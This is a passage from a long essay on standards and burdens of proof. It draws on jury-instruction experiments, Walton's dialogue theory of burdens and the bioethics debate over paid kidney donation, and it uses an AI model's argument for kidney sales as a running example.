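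McKeown and colleagues conclude that judges should always tell jurors what degree of probability justifies a guilty verdict. Roberts, who defends leaving "sure" undefined, could reply that these respondents had no trial, summing-up or written directions to help them. Still, the survey shows that "sure" alone doesn't convey one standard. People also don't seem to notice this. *Beyond a reasonable doubt* (2026), a study of 220 lay people, found that the concept was vague and varied from person to person. Yet those who said they understood a definition better were more confident about applying it and expected fewer wrongful verdicts.

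Small changes in wording can change the number people give. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson (2015) split 200 British adults into four groups of 50 and gave each group a different definition. American courts use two of these definitions. One refers to proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in their most important affairs, and the other to doubt that would make such a person hesitate. The average answer was 89.1% with the first and 39.9% with the second.

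Dhami and colleagues infer that the wording about doubt lowers the standard and could lead to more wrongful convictions. However, they also changed the question to match the definition. People who read the first definition said how much proof would make them willing to convict, and those who read the second said how much doubt would make them hesitate. Someone who hesitates at 40% doubt may be asking for 60% proof, so the two averages don't measure the same thing.

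The same study used a second method that is more informative about individuals, in which participants rated how well each of 21 percentages, from 0 to 100, could stand in for the phrase. Under both definitions, the typical person accepted a wide range of percentages to some degree. A reader who says "about 90%" may therefore have no sharp threshold to compare with anyone else's.

### Whether words or numbers change verdicts

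People may not apply the number they name, so other researchers look at verdicts. In experiments reviewed by Seltzer and colleagues, Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) had students act as jurors. Changing the verbal definition of the standard did not affect their verdicts, but when the standard was stated as 51%, 71% or 91%, they found for the defendant more often as the number rose. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (Kagehiro, 1990) reviewed studies of this kind and reported that a number combined with legal wording also had the intended effect, while wording alone did not.

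These results show that a group's verdicts change with the stated number, but not that its members agree more. If a stricter number reduces the share who find for the plaintiff from 60% to 40%, the group is as divided as before.

Later work mostly confirms that verbal definitions have weak effects. In a study that appears on the legal blog The Legal Watchdog (2018), participants received one of three instructions, for preponderance, clear and convincing evidence or reasonable doubt, with reasonable doubt left undefined. There was no statistically significant difference in conviction rates. *An experimental exploration of reasonable doubt* (Aimone, Hudja and colleagues, 2023) measured how much evidence people required before convicting under Wisconsin's definition, West Virginia's very different one, or no definition. The amounts were similar, and the researchers think this is because people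 already have their own idea of reasonable doubt and keep it.

There are exceptions. Kerr and colleagues found in 1976 that students were less likely to convict if they read that reasonable doubt meant any doubt at all. More recently, Colorado added a sentence to its jury instructions that refers to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* reports an experiment with 896 Americans in which this sentence made people more confident of guilt. Over a third of participants wrongly thought it gave the defence some of the burden of proof.

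McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a mock civil trial in which probabilistic evidence made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. Adding "51%" to the usual phrase "more probable than not" did not lead them to assign liability correctly. They may have distrusted a bare statistic, as most people do in the gatecrasher case. The number also changes the rule slightly, since a plaintiff whose claim is 50.01% likely to be true should win under the phrase but lose under the number.

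Publishing a definition doesn't ensure that people read a phrase as intended, either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Seltzer and colleagues cite a survey in which 556 members of the public took the phrase to mean about 65% to 75%. The survey paper recommended giving words and numbers together, as Kagehiro's review also suggests.

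### Reading a threshold off people's decisions

Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, ran the most detailed test of whether legal standards keep their meaning outside law. Each of 5,468 online participants read one short scenario and answered one yes-or-no question. In a legal scenario, investigators might report an 80% probability that DNA from a crime was Mark's, and the participant would decide whether Mark committed the crime. Non-legal scenarios came from areas such as medicine, science and finance, and one asked whether a patient had a genetic disorder.

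The researchers varied the stated probability from 20% to 100%. They also varied the instructions. Some participants read a definition of preponderance, some read a definition of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the rest received no standard and used their own sense of what was enough.

The researchers plotted the share of participants who said yes against the participants' own estimates of the strength of the evidence. They fitted an S-shaped curve and took the threshold to be the strength at which the curve crossed 50%. In an invented example, 45% of people say yes when they put the evidence at 70%, and 60% say yes when they put it at 80%. A straight line between these points puts the threshold at about 73%.

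A second experiment used moving dots instead of stories. In each of 180 trials, 72 participants watched dots on a screen and decided whether some of them were moving together. The strength of the evidence was the percentage of dots moving together. The thresholds in the two experiments were as follows:

| Instruction | Legal scenarios | Non-legal scenarios | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard given | 55.1% | 36.1% | 51.7% |
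| Preponderance | 60.7% | 52.2% | 64.8% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 82.6% | 66.1% | 71.1% |

In every column, people required the most evidence for proof beyond reasonable doubt and the least when they had no standard. The order of the standards therefore carries over to decisions outside law, but the levels do not. The threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt was more than 16 points lower in the non-legal scenarios than in the legal ones, and the threshold for preponderance was more than eight points lower. A writer who uses "beyond reasonable doubt" for a medical or scientific question, expecting readers to take it as "about 90%", may find that they take it as something closer to two-thirds.

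Hartsough and colleagues found that people given no standard used an intuitive threshold below those for both preponderance and reasonable doubt. This counts against an older explanation of why lay people in surveys tend to set preponderance too high and reasonable doubt too low. Some researchers had suggested that both move towards a single intuitive threshold in between. Hartsough and colleagues suspect that the formal wording of the preponderance instruction makes people more cautious than the law intends.

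Unlike several earlier experiments, this one also found a clear effect of verbal instructions. One likely reason is that it covered a wide range of evidence. In a study with a single case, people with different thresholds can still give the same verdict if the evidence meets everyone's threshold or no one's.

These thresholds describe groups, however, and don't show much about how far individuals agree. At the threshold, by definition, half the people say yes, so two participants picked at random would disagree half the time. Where 80% say yes, they would disagree about a third of the time. A steep curve means that people split over only a narrow range of evidence, and in the legal and non-legal scenarios the curve was steepest for preponderance. Under the reasonable-doubt instruction, some people said no even when the evidence was at 100%. Because each participant in the scenarios decided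 only once, the curve can't distinguish people who have different firm thresholds from people who waver.

### Why the legal thresholds were higher

Hartsough and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between legal and non-legal scenarios, including a difference in wording. The medical scenario gave the probability of what the participant had to decide, but the legal one gave the probability that the DNA was Mark's and then asked whether Mark did it. A participant could believe the DNA was his and still doubt his guilt. Rewriting the legal scenarios to remove this extra step lowered the thresholds, but not enough to close the gap.

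Participants might also have imagined a criminal trial even when applying the civil standard, so the researchers told some of them that the person faced a civil lawsuit. This did not lower the threshold for preponderance.

A third experiment tested the most natural explanation, that people demand more evidence because a legal finding does more harm. The researchers stated the consequences of a yes, such as a loss of $10,000 or $100,000, or one year or ten years of prison or illness. They also made the non-legal scenarios as long as the legal ones. The size of the harm had almost no effect on the threshold, although a separate group rated the larger harms as clearly more severe. The threshold for a legal decision costing someone $10,000 was higher than for any non-legal decision costing $100,000.

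If only the harm of a mistaken "yes" increases, the error-cost formula requires a higher threshold. The participants didn't raise theirs, at least when they saw a single cost with nothing to compare it to. They may have assumed that a heavier penalty meant a worse offence, which would make a mistaken "no" more harmful too. Simon and Mahan's judges likewise gave almost the same number for every crime, from 8.7 for petty larceny to 9.2 for murder.

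Hartsough and colleagues suggest that people see a legal finding against someone as harmful in itself, whatever the penalty, whereas a costly medical treatment may at least help the patient. None of their experiments tests this directly. If they are right, the threshold depends on what kind of decision people think they are making. Readers who think the kidney question is about protecting the poor might then set a different threshold from those who think it is about treating the sick, even under the same named standard.

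### Two people hearing the same case

Simon and Mahan also played their jurors and students a forty-minute recording of a homicide trial and asked for verdicts. Of the 37 jurors who gave a verdict straight away, 51% said guilty. The other 32 first estimated the probability that the defendant did it, and 38% of them then said guilty. The students leaned towards acquittal, and they too convicted less often when they gave a probability first. Asking for a number may make people more cautious, but the groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

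The jurors' probability estimates suggest that they split because they viewed the evidence very differently, though they had all heard the same recording. Among those who estimated a probability first, the ones who convicted put it at 6.8 out of ten on average, and the ones who acquitted put it at 3.0. A common threshold of five out of ten would probably have left most of their verdicts unchanged. A threshold of nine would have led many of them to agree on acquittal. A shared threshold makes people agree only when all their estimates fall on the same side of it.

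Discussion helped somewhat. The jurors deliberated in groups of six for about thirty minutes. Five of their ten juries acquitted, one convicted and four could not agree. Eleven of the fourteen student juries acquitted and three could not agree. Among individual jurors who had given a verdict before deliberating, guilty votes fell from 51% to 32%.

Participants in these studies judged questions of fact rather than moral claims. They decided whether a man had committed a crime, whether a patient had a disorder or whether dots were moving together. In Hartsough's scenarios, they also started from a stated probability. The kidney argument doesn't give one, so its readers are more like the jurors who heard the recording and had to judge the strength of the case themselves. But those jurors knew they were estimating the chance that the defendant did it. Two readers might both rate the case for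 paid donation at seven out of ten, one meaning that it is probably right and the other that the reasons for it are much weightier than the reasons against.

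## Walton on who must prove what

Two people who agree on how much support a claim needs can still disagree about who has to provide it. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton worked on this problem from his 1988 article *Burden of Proof* to his book *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014). He thought the claim alone doesn't determine who must prove it, because a burden of proof belongs to a dialogue with a purpose. In the article, he defined the burden as an allocation, made within a dialogue, of how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other.

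Walton gives the example of a Canadian television programme called *The Great Debate*. The audience voted on an issue, heard two speakers and voted again, and the speaker who had gained support won. If 20 viewers out of 100 favoured paid kidney donation before the debate and 35 favoured it afterwards, the speaker for paid donation would win the debate but lose a referendum with the same audience and the same arguments.

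### Persuasion, inquiry and deliberation

Walton classifies dialogues by their starting situation and the participants' shared goal. Persuasion begins with a conflict of opinions, which the participants try to resolve or at least clarify. An inquiry begins with a need for proof, and its participants try to prove or disprove a hypothesis. A deliberation begins with a practical choice, and its participants look for the best course of action. In *Dialogical Empiricism*, Rhode (2017) found that the participants in over 95% of a sample of philosophical dialogues were trying to persuade each other.

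Walton also divides every dialogue into three stages. In a persuasion dialogue, the participants use the opening stage to fix who has to prove what, and to which standard. Walton calls this the global burden, and it stays the same to the end. In the argumentation stage they make and challenge arguments, and anyone who asserts something takes on a local burden to support it if asked. In the closing stage they judge, from all the arguments, whether each side has met its global burden.

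In what Walton calls a dispute, both sides have a global burden. A theist has to prove that God exists, and an atheist has to prove that God does not. In a dissent, only one side has that burden, so an agnostic can win just by casting doubt on the theist's arguments. A reader who tells the AI model that its kidney argument is unconvincing is in a dissent, but if the reader adds that the law should keep the ban, it becomes a dispute and the reader has to give reasons too. A one-sided burden settles a close case because the side that has it loses if it falls short, whereas in a dispute both sides can fall short and leave the case unsettled.

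An inquiry also has a particular proposition to prove from the start. *Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) reports that Walton and two co-authors thought inquiries characteristically set a high standard of proof. Investigators of a plane crash, for instance, would not announce a cause just because it was slightly more likely than not.

Deliberation begins with a question instead of a claim, so at first nobody has anything to prove. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, gives the example of a group deciding where to go for dinner. People may first mention restaurants they don't intend to defend. Once someone argues for Ricardo's because its food is organic, the others can ask for evidence. Walton thinks the group has then moved into a persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation. He also thinks the proposal with the strongest support should win, even by a small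 margin.

Godden and Wells object that even a tentative suggestion comes with a burden. If someone suggests a restaurant that closed last year, the suggestion is bad, and the others can say so before anyone recommends going there. On their account, a person who proposes an option must be able to show that the group could take it, and a person who recommends it must show that the group should take it. They accept Walton's point that nobody needs to have a burden at the very beginning.

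The type of dialogue affects what the model has to show when it argues for paying for kidneys. If the question is whether the law should permit payment, the model needs to defend payment against the objections to it. If a legislature is asking how to shorten the waiting list, the model also needs to show that payment is better than the other ways of getting more kidneys.

The stage at which a burden arises can also matter. In the United States, patients died after taking drugs that contained contaminated heparin, an imported blood thinner. A member of a congressional committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that an imported ingredient was unsafe, and suggested that the importer should have to show that it was safe. An untested shipment would enter the country under the rule he criticised but not under his proposal.

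Supporters of the precautionary principle want something like his rule for any action that might do severe or irreversible harm. Walton's 1988 article left room for this by giving safety as a reason to put a heavier burden on one side from the start, as when a doctor in an emergency presumes that the patient's life is in danger. By 2010 he thought that a deliberation should start with equal burdens even when public safety is at stake. Whoever fears harm must first offer at least a scintilla of evidence. The proposer must then show that the action is safe, to a standard that depends on how serious and likely the harm is and on the benefits of acting. The proposer may end up with a heavy burden either way, but on Walton's later view an importer could wait until someone gave a reason for concern before having to show safety.

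The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that burdens of proof have the same role outside court. In *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007), they argue that courts have to make practical decisions, while people in a critical discussion often want only to adjust their confidence in a claim, and may not care whether that confidence passes a threshold. Their objection limits Walton's theory but fits his idea that the burden depends on the purpose of the dialogue. Two friends discussing kidney sales over dinner don't need to decide who wins if their arguments are equally strong, though each can still expect the other to give reasons.

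### Five burdens in a murder trial

In *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens*, Gordon and Walton distinguish five burdens, including the burdens of production and persuasion. Prakken and Sartor had already distinguished three of them in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009).

| Burden | What the party must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming | State a claim and the facts behind it | The court does not consider the claim |
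| Questioning | Deny or question the other side's claim | The claim counts as conceded |
| Production | Bring enough evidence on the issue | The judge decides the issue against them |
| Persuasion | Meet the proof standard by the end | They lose the issue |
| Tactical | Add arguments if they would lose should the debate stop now | They risk losing the issue |

The burden of questioning is easy to overlook. In Dutch and Italian civil cases, a judge must accept a factual claim that the other side does not contest, even if nobody has offered evidence for it. Walton imagines a similar case outside court, in which a member of parliament asks why her constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The minister replies that the government is doing its best to retrain employees. He could have asked her to justify her description of the cuts, but he let it stand.

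Self-defence shows how the other burdens work together. In a California murder trial, the prosecution must prove that the accused killed the victim with malice aforethought. It doesn't have to anticipate every possible defence, so the accused has to raise self-defence and bring some evidence of it. If there is too little evidence, the judge decides the issue against the accused. If there is enough, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused did not act in self-defence.

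Prakken and Sartor follow a trial of this kind. The prosecution first brings convincing evidence of an intentional killing. The accused would now lose if the trial stopped, and so has the tactical burden. A defence witness then says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. If the judge finds this sufficient, the accused has met the burden of production, and the tactical burden moves to the prosecution because the jury may now have a reasonable doubt. The prosecution calls a witness who says that the accused had time to run away, which returns the tactical burden to the accused. The defence answers that this witness was a friend of the victim, which undercuts the testimony and gives the prosecution the tactical burden again.

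The tactical burden has gone back and forth, but the prosecution has had the burden of persuasion throughout. The accused's burden of production ended when the judge accepted the knife evidence, and it didn't pass to anyone else. For this reason, Prakken and Sartor hold that only the tactical burden shifts. The tactical burden is also harder for the prosecution to meet, because the prosecution has to remove reasonable doubt about self-defence, while the accused only has to create it.

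The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought that the burden of production shifts too, as Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) note in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*. Prakken and Sartor think that people who say this confuse the burden of production with the tactical burden. But American civil trials give Wigmore's view some support, because the plaintiff's evidence may be so strong that no reasonable jury could find for the defendant. The judge can then rule for the plaintiff unless the defendant produces evidence, so the defendant faces more than a tactical risk. One could say either that the burden of production has shifted or that the defendant has acquired a new one. Walton wasn't consistent. With Gordon he reserved shifting for the tactical burden, but in his paper on deliberation, from the same year, he wrote that the burden of production can shift back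 and forth.

Because of the burden of persuasion, evenly balanced evidence can lead to opposite results in different cases. Suppose a defendant in a contract case claims she was insane when she accepted the offer. She has to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, so she loses the issue if the evidence is balanced. But if the evidence on self-defence is equally balanced in a criminal case, the accused wins. Legal systems also differ in who bears the same burden. Walton's 1988 article describes a rule in some American states under which people injured by someone else's negligence had to prove that their own carelessness had not contributed to the injury. In England, the defendant had to prove that it had.

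### Presumptions and arguments from ignorance

A presumption lets people infer one thing from another until someone provides evidence to the contrary. For example, courts may presume that a person is dead if they disappeared without explanation more than seven years ago. A relative who needs to establish the death then has to prove only the disappearance, and anyone who disagrees has to provide evidence that the missing person is alive. Gordon and colleagues point out that merely questioning a legal presumption is not enough to overcome it.

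The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose work Walton's 1988 article draws on, held that a burden of proof also creates a presumption: if someone has the burden of proving a claim, others may presume that it is false until that person proves it. Walton argues that it is sometimes legitimate to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it, and that the burden of proof often explains when. Textbooks call such reasoning the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, and Rescher's presumption resembles it.

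In one of Walton's cases, a woman says a dry cleaner lost a dress she left there. She has no receipt, and the cleaner's books don't mention the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the woman hasn't proved she left it there. She might reply that the cleaner can't prove she didn't, so the court should believe her. Both arguments draw a conclusion from a lack of proof, but the customer has the burden of proof, so the judge can accept only the argument against her.

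The court will treat her claim as unproved and refuse compensation, but the ruling doesn't show that she never brought in the dress. Similarly, a legislature that puts the burden of proof on supporters of a ban on kidney sales could lift the ban because nobody had shown that payment harms donors, without having learned that payment is harmless.

Other arguments from ignorance don't depend on a burden in this way. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a spy, that is some evidence that he isn't one. Walton suggests that this may not be an argument from ignorance. He also describes a man, Larry, who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded and sensibly treats it as loaded. Larry has no evidence that it is, but wrongly treating it as unloaded could kill someone, while wrongly treating it as loaded would do him very little harm.

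### Whether a question is enough

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument, and its critical questions are the standard ways of challenging it. In the scheme for argument from expert opinion, the premises are that a person is an expert in a certain field and asserts a claim in that field, and the conclusion is that the claim is plausibly true. Walton gives six critical questions:

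1. How credible is the person as an expert?
2. Are they an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
3. Does what they said imply the claim?
4. Are they reliable?
5. Is the claim consistent with what other experts say?
6. Is the claim supported by evidence?

Suppose the AI model cites a transplant surgeon to show that payment would attract more donors, and a reader asks one of these questions. Under the shifting burden theory, the argument fails until the model answers satisfactorily, whereas under the backup evidence theory, it stands until the reader supports the question with some evidence. Gordon and Walton observe in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework* that each theory fits some of the questions better than the other does.

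The shifting burden theory suits the question about the surgeon's field. Someone can know a great deal about transplanting kidneys without knowing how payment affects the number of donors, and the argument depends on the surgeon knowing both. A reader who asks about the field is therefore asking the model to support an assumption it has already made. The theory also suits the question about evidence, because someone who cites an expert should be able to find out what evidence the expert based the opinion on.

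Letting a question stop an argument without a supporting reason works badly for the question about reliability, because anyone could then stop any argument from expert opinion by asking whether the expert was honest. A reader who doubts the surgeon should give a reason, such as that she owns shares in a company that would arrange the sales. The question about other experts is similar. A reader who knows of a dissenting economist can name them, but the model can't easily show that no expert anywhere disagrees.

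Gordon and colleagues describe a more detailed classification by Bart Verheij, who works on computer models of argument. He observes that a critical question can challenge a premise, point to an exception, state a condition for using the scheme properly or suggest a counterargument. He considers questions that challenge a premise redundant, since they amount to asking whether the premise is true. Gordon and colleagues reply that asking them can still matter in a dialogue, because if the other side's silence counts as consent, a premise may need no support until someone questions it.

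Choosing between the theories therefore means deciding, for each question, who should have the burden of proof. The Carneades system records that choice in the type of premise it assigns to the question. Walton seems to have decided one important case differently at different times. In the deliberation paper, he wrote that just asking about the side effects of a proposed action could be enough to cast doubt on an argument for it. Walton and Gordon (2015), in *Formalizing Informal Logic*, treat bad side effects as an exception, which the objector has to support. On the earlier view, a reader could therefore cast doubt on an argument for paying donors just by asking whether payment would discourage unpaid donors, but on the later view the reader needs some evidence that it would.

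### Arguing about the burden itself

Walton argued in 1988 that burdens of proof are useful partly because they bring arguments to an end. Two sides can answer each other indefinitely, but if one of them has a burden, it is possible to tell after a limited number of moves whether that side has met it. This doesn't help if the two sides can't agree on who has the burden.

Walton illustrates the problem with a debate in Rhode Island about no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident. In a dialogue he constructs, supporters propose the system because insurance rates are too high. Opponents ask them to prove that it would lower rates. The supporters ask the opponents to prove that it would not, and each side insists that the other go first. By the end, the supporters have claimed that it would lower rates, but neither side has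 given any evidence.

Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, extend a set of rules for persuasion so that participants can argue about the burden of proof as a separate issue. They find that such arguments are often implicitly about the exact form of a rule. For example, one lawyer might say that offer and acceptance create a contract unless the person accepting was insane, and another that they create a contract if that person was sane. The lawyers agree about who is bound, but the first wording suggests that the defendant must prove insanity, and the second that the plaintiff must prove sanity. Similarly, two readers could agree that exploitation makes a kidney sale wrong but disagree about whether a seller must show that nobody exploited them.

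*Metadialogues And Meta-Arguments* (2006) quotes the Dutch philosopher Erik Krabbe's definition of a metadialogue as a dialogue about one or more dialogues. A separate argument about the burden is one example. Walton adopted the idea for disputes about burdens. He wanted participants to set the global burden early, use it as a guide when local burdens came into question, and move to a metadialogue if they still disagreed.

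Krabbe's *Metadialogues* (2002) describes several difficulties with metadialogues, two of which affect disputes about burdens. One is fairness. Some complaints about procedure help a discussion continue, but others are nit-picking, and a losing side could keep raising the second kind to avoid answering. The other is an infinite regress, because people who argue about the rules of a discussion can go on to argue about the rules of that argument. If the two sides in Rhode Island debate who must prove something about insurance rates, they may then disagree about who has the burden of proof in that debate.

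Courts stop the regress by giving someone the power to decide. In *Carrera*, the parties disagreed about how strongly the employer had to prove that its workers were exempt from overtime, and the U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter. The Court gave reasons, but its ruling would have bound the parties even if they had found those reasons weak.

Without a judge, Walton's approach depends on what people agree on in the opening stage. Godden and Wells call that stage a fiction in ordinary argument, because people usually discover what they agree on one move at a time. In their view, every burden is local, and a disagreement about it starts a new dialogue with a burden of its own. Melchior (2024) argues more generally that people must already agree about which arguments are rational in order to persuade each other, and that they can't establish that agreement entirely by argument without an infinite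 regress. If the same is true of burdens, a metadialogue can move the disagreement to a point on which people happen to agree, but it can't guarantee that such a point exists.

People who disagree about who has the burden of proof often share a view that can settle the question. If the two readers of the kidney argument both accept that anyone who wants to change a law should justify the change, they can return to the argument itself. Otherwise, they will need to find something else they agree on. They could also ask a third person to decide, which would end the dispute without necessarily giving either of them a reason to change their mind.

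## Whether either side of a moral debate bears the burden of proof

People in moral debates often try to settle who has the burden of proof by making a prima facie case, an argument that supports a conclusion at first sight. They then say that the conclusion stands unless their opponents refute the argument. In *Burden of proof in bioethics* (2015), Julian Koplin and Michael Selgelid call this a common strategy and give examples from debates about organ sales, human enhancement and the precautionary principle.

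The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards argues in this way for paid kidney donation in her book *The Ethics of Transplants* (2012). Koplin and Selgelid set out and criticise her argument in *Kidney Sales and the Burden of Proof*. Like the AI model, she starts from the claim that payment could plausibly provide more kidneys and so save lives, and she takes this to create a presumption in favour of sales. On her view, anyone who wants to keep the ban then has to justify it despite the suffering and deaths that will result from it.

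Radcliffe Richards separates objections in principle from objections in practice. An objection in principle succeeds only if allowing sales would directly violate an uncontroversial moral principle that is more powerful than the principle of saving lives. Someone who objects in practice, for example because sales would harm the sellers, has to give positive evidence of the harm, show that it would outweigh the benefits, and show that other ways of reducing it have failed. Even then, Radcliffe Richards would treat the ban as provisional and keep looking for ways to make sales safer. She thinks no objection so far has met the burden.

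She complains that two-sided debates often become "confused noise", in which people pile up arguments that contradict one another. Her method has the advantage of taking one objection at a time, which makes it easier to see what each is meant to show. A critic of the AI model's kidney argument, for instance, would have to choose between the two readings of its remark about poverty.

### Koplin and Selgelid's objections

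The most basic objection is that a prima facie case is too easy to make. Opponents of sales can point out that a legal market might pressure poor people to sell, which is bad on the face of it. Radcliffe Richards's reasoning would then create a presumption against sales and put the burden of proof on their supporters. Each side would have to refute the other, and both would win by default if neither succeeded.

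Koplin and Selgelid think the same contradiction arises even among people who only want more kidneys. Hospitals could discard fewer organs from dead donors, and governments could repay living donors' expenses. More radically, the state could hold an "organ draft", an idea they take from the philosopher Samuel Kerstein, and require healthy citizens chosen at random to give a kidney. Each of these proposals has a prima facie case. This version of the objection is weaker, because a government can both repay expenses and allow sales, so the two presumptions need not conflict unless one proposal excludes the other. For example, Radcliffe Richards presumes in favour of a market with few restrictions, but a system in which the state bought every kidney might do more for patients who couldn't afford to buy one.

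Her second reason for the presumption is that the sellers would gain financially. Koplin and Selgelid reply that this only adds a consideration on one side, and the other side may have several too. A supporter of sales could instead rely on the principle that the state must always justify a prohibition, but someone who thinks the law should above all protect the poor from exploitation may not accept that principle.

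Another problem is what to conclude when opponents fail to meet the burden. Many philosophers who criticise organ markets discuss one difficulty and deliberately leave open whether markets would be desirable overall. If they haven't shown that the ban is right, all things considered, that may be because they weren't trying to.

Radcliffe Richards also demands better evidence from critics of a legal kidney market than from its supporters. Studies of people who have sold kidneys often report physical, mental and financial harm, but most of these sales were illegal. She sets the studies aside because a legal market might treat sellers better. That is possible, but critics could get evidence from a legal market only by first lifting the ban they defend. Yet she gives no evidence that payment would increase the supply of kidneys, although some people expect it to discourage unpaid donors. Koplin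 and Selgelid think weak evidence of harm should still count, though less than strong evidence.

Their last criticism is that her method never adds the objections together. Someone might prefer the safest car to a cheaper one, and also to a more reliable one, but still prefer a car that is both cheaper and more reliable. Similarly, pressure on the poor and harm to sellers might each matter less than the lives saved, but matter more in combination. Koplin and Selgelid accept that this makes no difference if, as Radcliffe Richards believes, the existing objections have no force. She could also avoid the problem by letting opponents present all their objections at once. But this would not answer the most basic criticism, since opponents could still claim a presumption of their own.

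Koplin and Selgelid conclude that policymakers have the burden of proof, rather than either side of the debate. Policymakers must be able to justify whatever they choose, whether they keep the ban, allow sales or only run a trial. This treats the proposals equally, but a legislature still wouldn't know what to do if the reasons seemed evenly balanced, and doing nothing would leave the ban in place.

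### When an unequal burden has a purpose

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that whether one side should have a heavier burden depends on the purpose of the discussion. A formal debate is largely meant to show how well the speakers argue, so a debating association in Auckland tells adjudicators that even a weak argument stands until the other team rebuts it. That rule would be strange in a discussion meant to find out whether the argument was right.

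Courts have aims besides truth, according to Dare and Kingsbury. In one New Zealand case, police found marijuana in a man's pocket, but the judge dismissed the charge because the search had been illegal. The presumption of innocence likewise protects people's rights and doesn't require anyone to believe the defendant is innocent. Safety can justify an unequal burden outside court. If a handyman asks whether a borrowed ladder is safe, its owner has to give him a reason to think so, and the handyman doesn't have to show it is dangerous.

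Dare and Kingsbury think that both sides should normally have the same burden of proof when the main aim is truth. Their example is stomach ulcers, which doctors used to blame on excess acid. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link with a bacterium. A gastroenterology conference turned down Marshall's study, although it accepted 59 of 67 submissions. A trial in 1988 clearly showed the role of the bacterium, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the medical profession put too heavy a burden on the new theory.

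They concede that doctors had some reason for caution, because the existing drugs were safe and effective while the antibiotics had side effects. The burdens of proof for the same claim about bacteria might therefore be equal when a scientist asks what causes ulcers but unequal when a doctor asks what to prescribe.

Dare and Kingsbury also accept that an unequal burden can help people find the truth. Tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers have the records. Buyers of used cars have to look for faults themselves because sellers have a motive to hide them. It could be fair to require a company that arranged kidney sales to show how the sellers fared, since the company would have the best access to the facts. But neither side has better access than the other to the answer to the moral question.

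Someone who only wants to know whether the law should permit kidney sales is looking for the truth, so on this account both sides should give reasons. A legislature has to act, and may have reason to fear one mistake more than the other. But the kind of caution that protects the handyman doesn't favour either side here, because lifting the ban puts sellers at risk and keeping it puts patients at risk.

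### Having reasons and giving them

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) reply that people use "burden of proof" for two different requirements. An attitudinal burden requires someone to have enough evidence for their position, and a dialectical burden requires them to provide that evidence in a discussion. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct and someone who denies it both need grounds for their belief. But normally only the person who denies it has to give those grounds, because asking for proof of everything would waste time.

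Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury about attitudinal burdens. If people care only about truth, any evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount, so neither side needs less evidence than the other. An attitudinal burden is unequal only if one possible mistake would be worse than the other, as with the ladder. A driver late for an appointment who comes to an unexpected fork in the road has no such reason to favour left or right.

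Dialectical burdens are often unequal even if everyone wants only the truth, because nobody has time to examine every claim. Historians don't need to answer someone who says the Crimean War never happened until that person gives them a reason to take the idea seriously.

This distinction fits much of the kidney argument. The AI model doesn't need to prove that patients die waiting for kidneys, since this is well established and a reader who denied it would have to say why. But people disagree about whether the model's conclusion is more like the claim about dinosaurs or the claim about the Crimean War. Readers who find the sale of organs outrageous will expect a strong argument from the model, while those who think adults can obviously do as they like with their own bodies will expect one from its critics.

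Aijaz and colleagues propose that when people acknowledge that they disagree and want to reach a common view, anyone who takes a position should be ready to defend it when asked. Supporters and opponents of kidney sales would then both have a dialectical burden, but a reader who took no position would not.

Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, derives a similar rule from philosophers' aims. Rhode finds no successful argument of principle for or against treating some claims, such as those of common sense, as correct until someone argues against them. But because analytic philosophers mostly try to persuade their opponents, Rhode concludes that they should support or withdraw any claim an opponent questions. Rhode also argues that philosophers, unlike courts, have no practical need for default positions, because nothing outside academic life depends on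 their answers. This reason is hard to accept in the case of kidney sales, where a legislature might act on the answer.

### Thresholds and prior probabilities

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford doubt that burdens of proof work the same way outside court. Aijaz and colleagues quote them as saying that a burden needs a level of conviction above which someone should act, given the benefits and drawbacks of acting. Such a level exists only when there is a decision to make.

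Suppose a reader thinks it 40% likely that the law should permit kidney sales, and then learns something that is three times as probable if it should as if it shouldn't. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's odds rise from two to three up to two to one, a probability of about 67%. This calculation doesn't determine whether 67% is enough, and a reader who doesn't have to vote can be 67% confident without setting a threshold. A legislator who has to vote can set one with the error-cost formula. If she thought the two possible mistakes equally bad, her threshold would be 50% and she would vote for permission. If she thought wrongly permitting sales was three times as bad as wrongly banning them, her threshold would be 75% and she would vote against.

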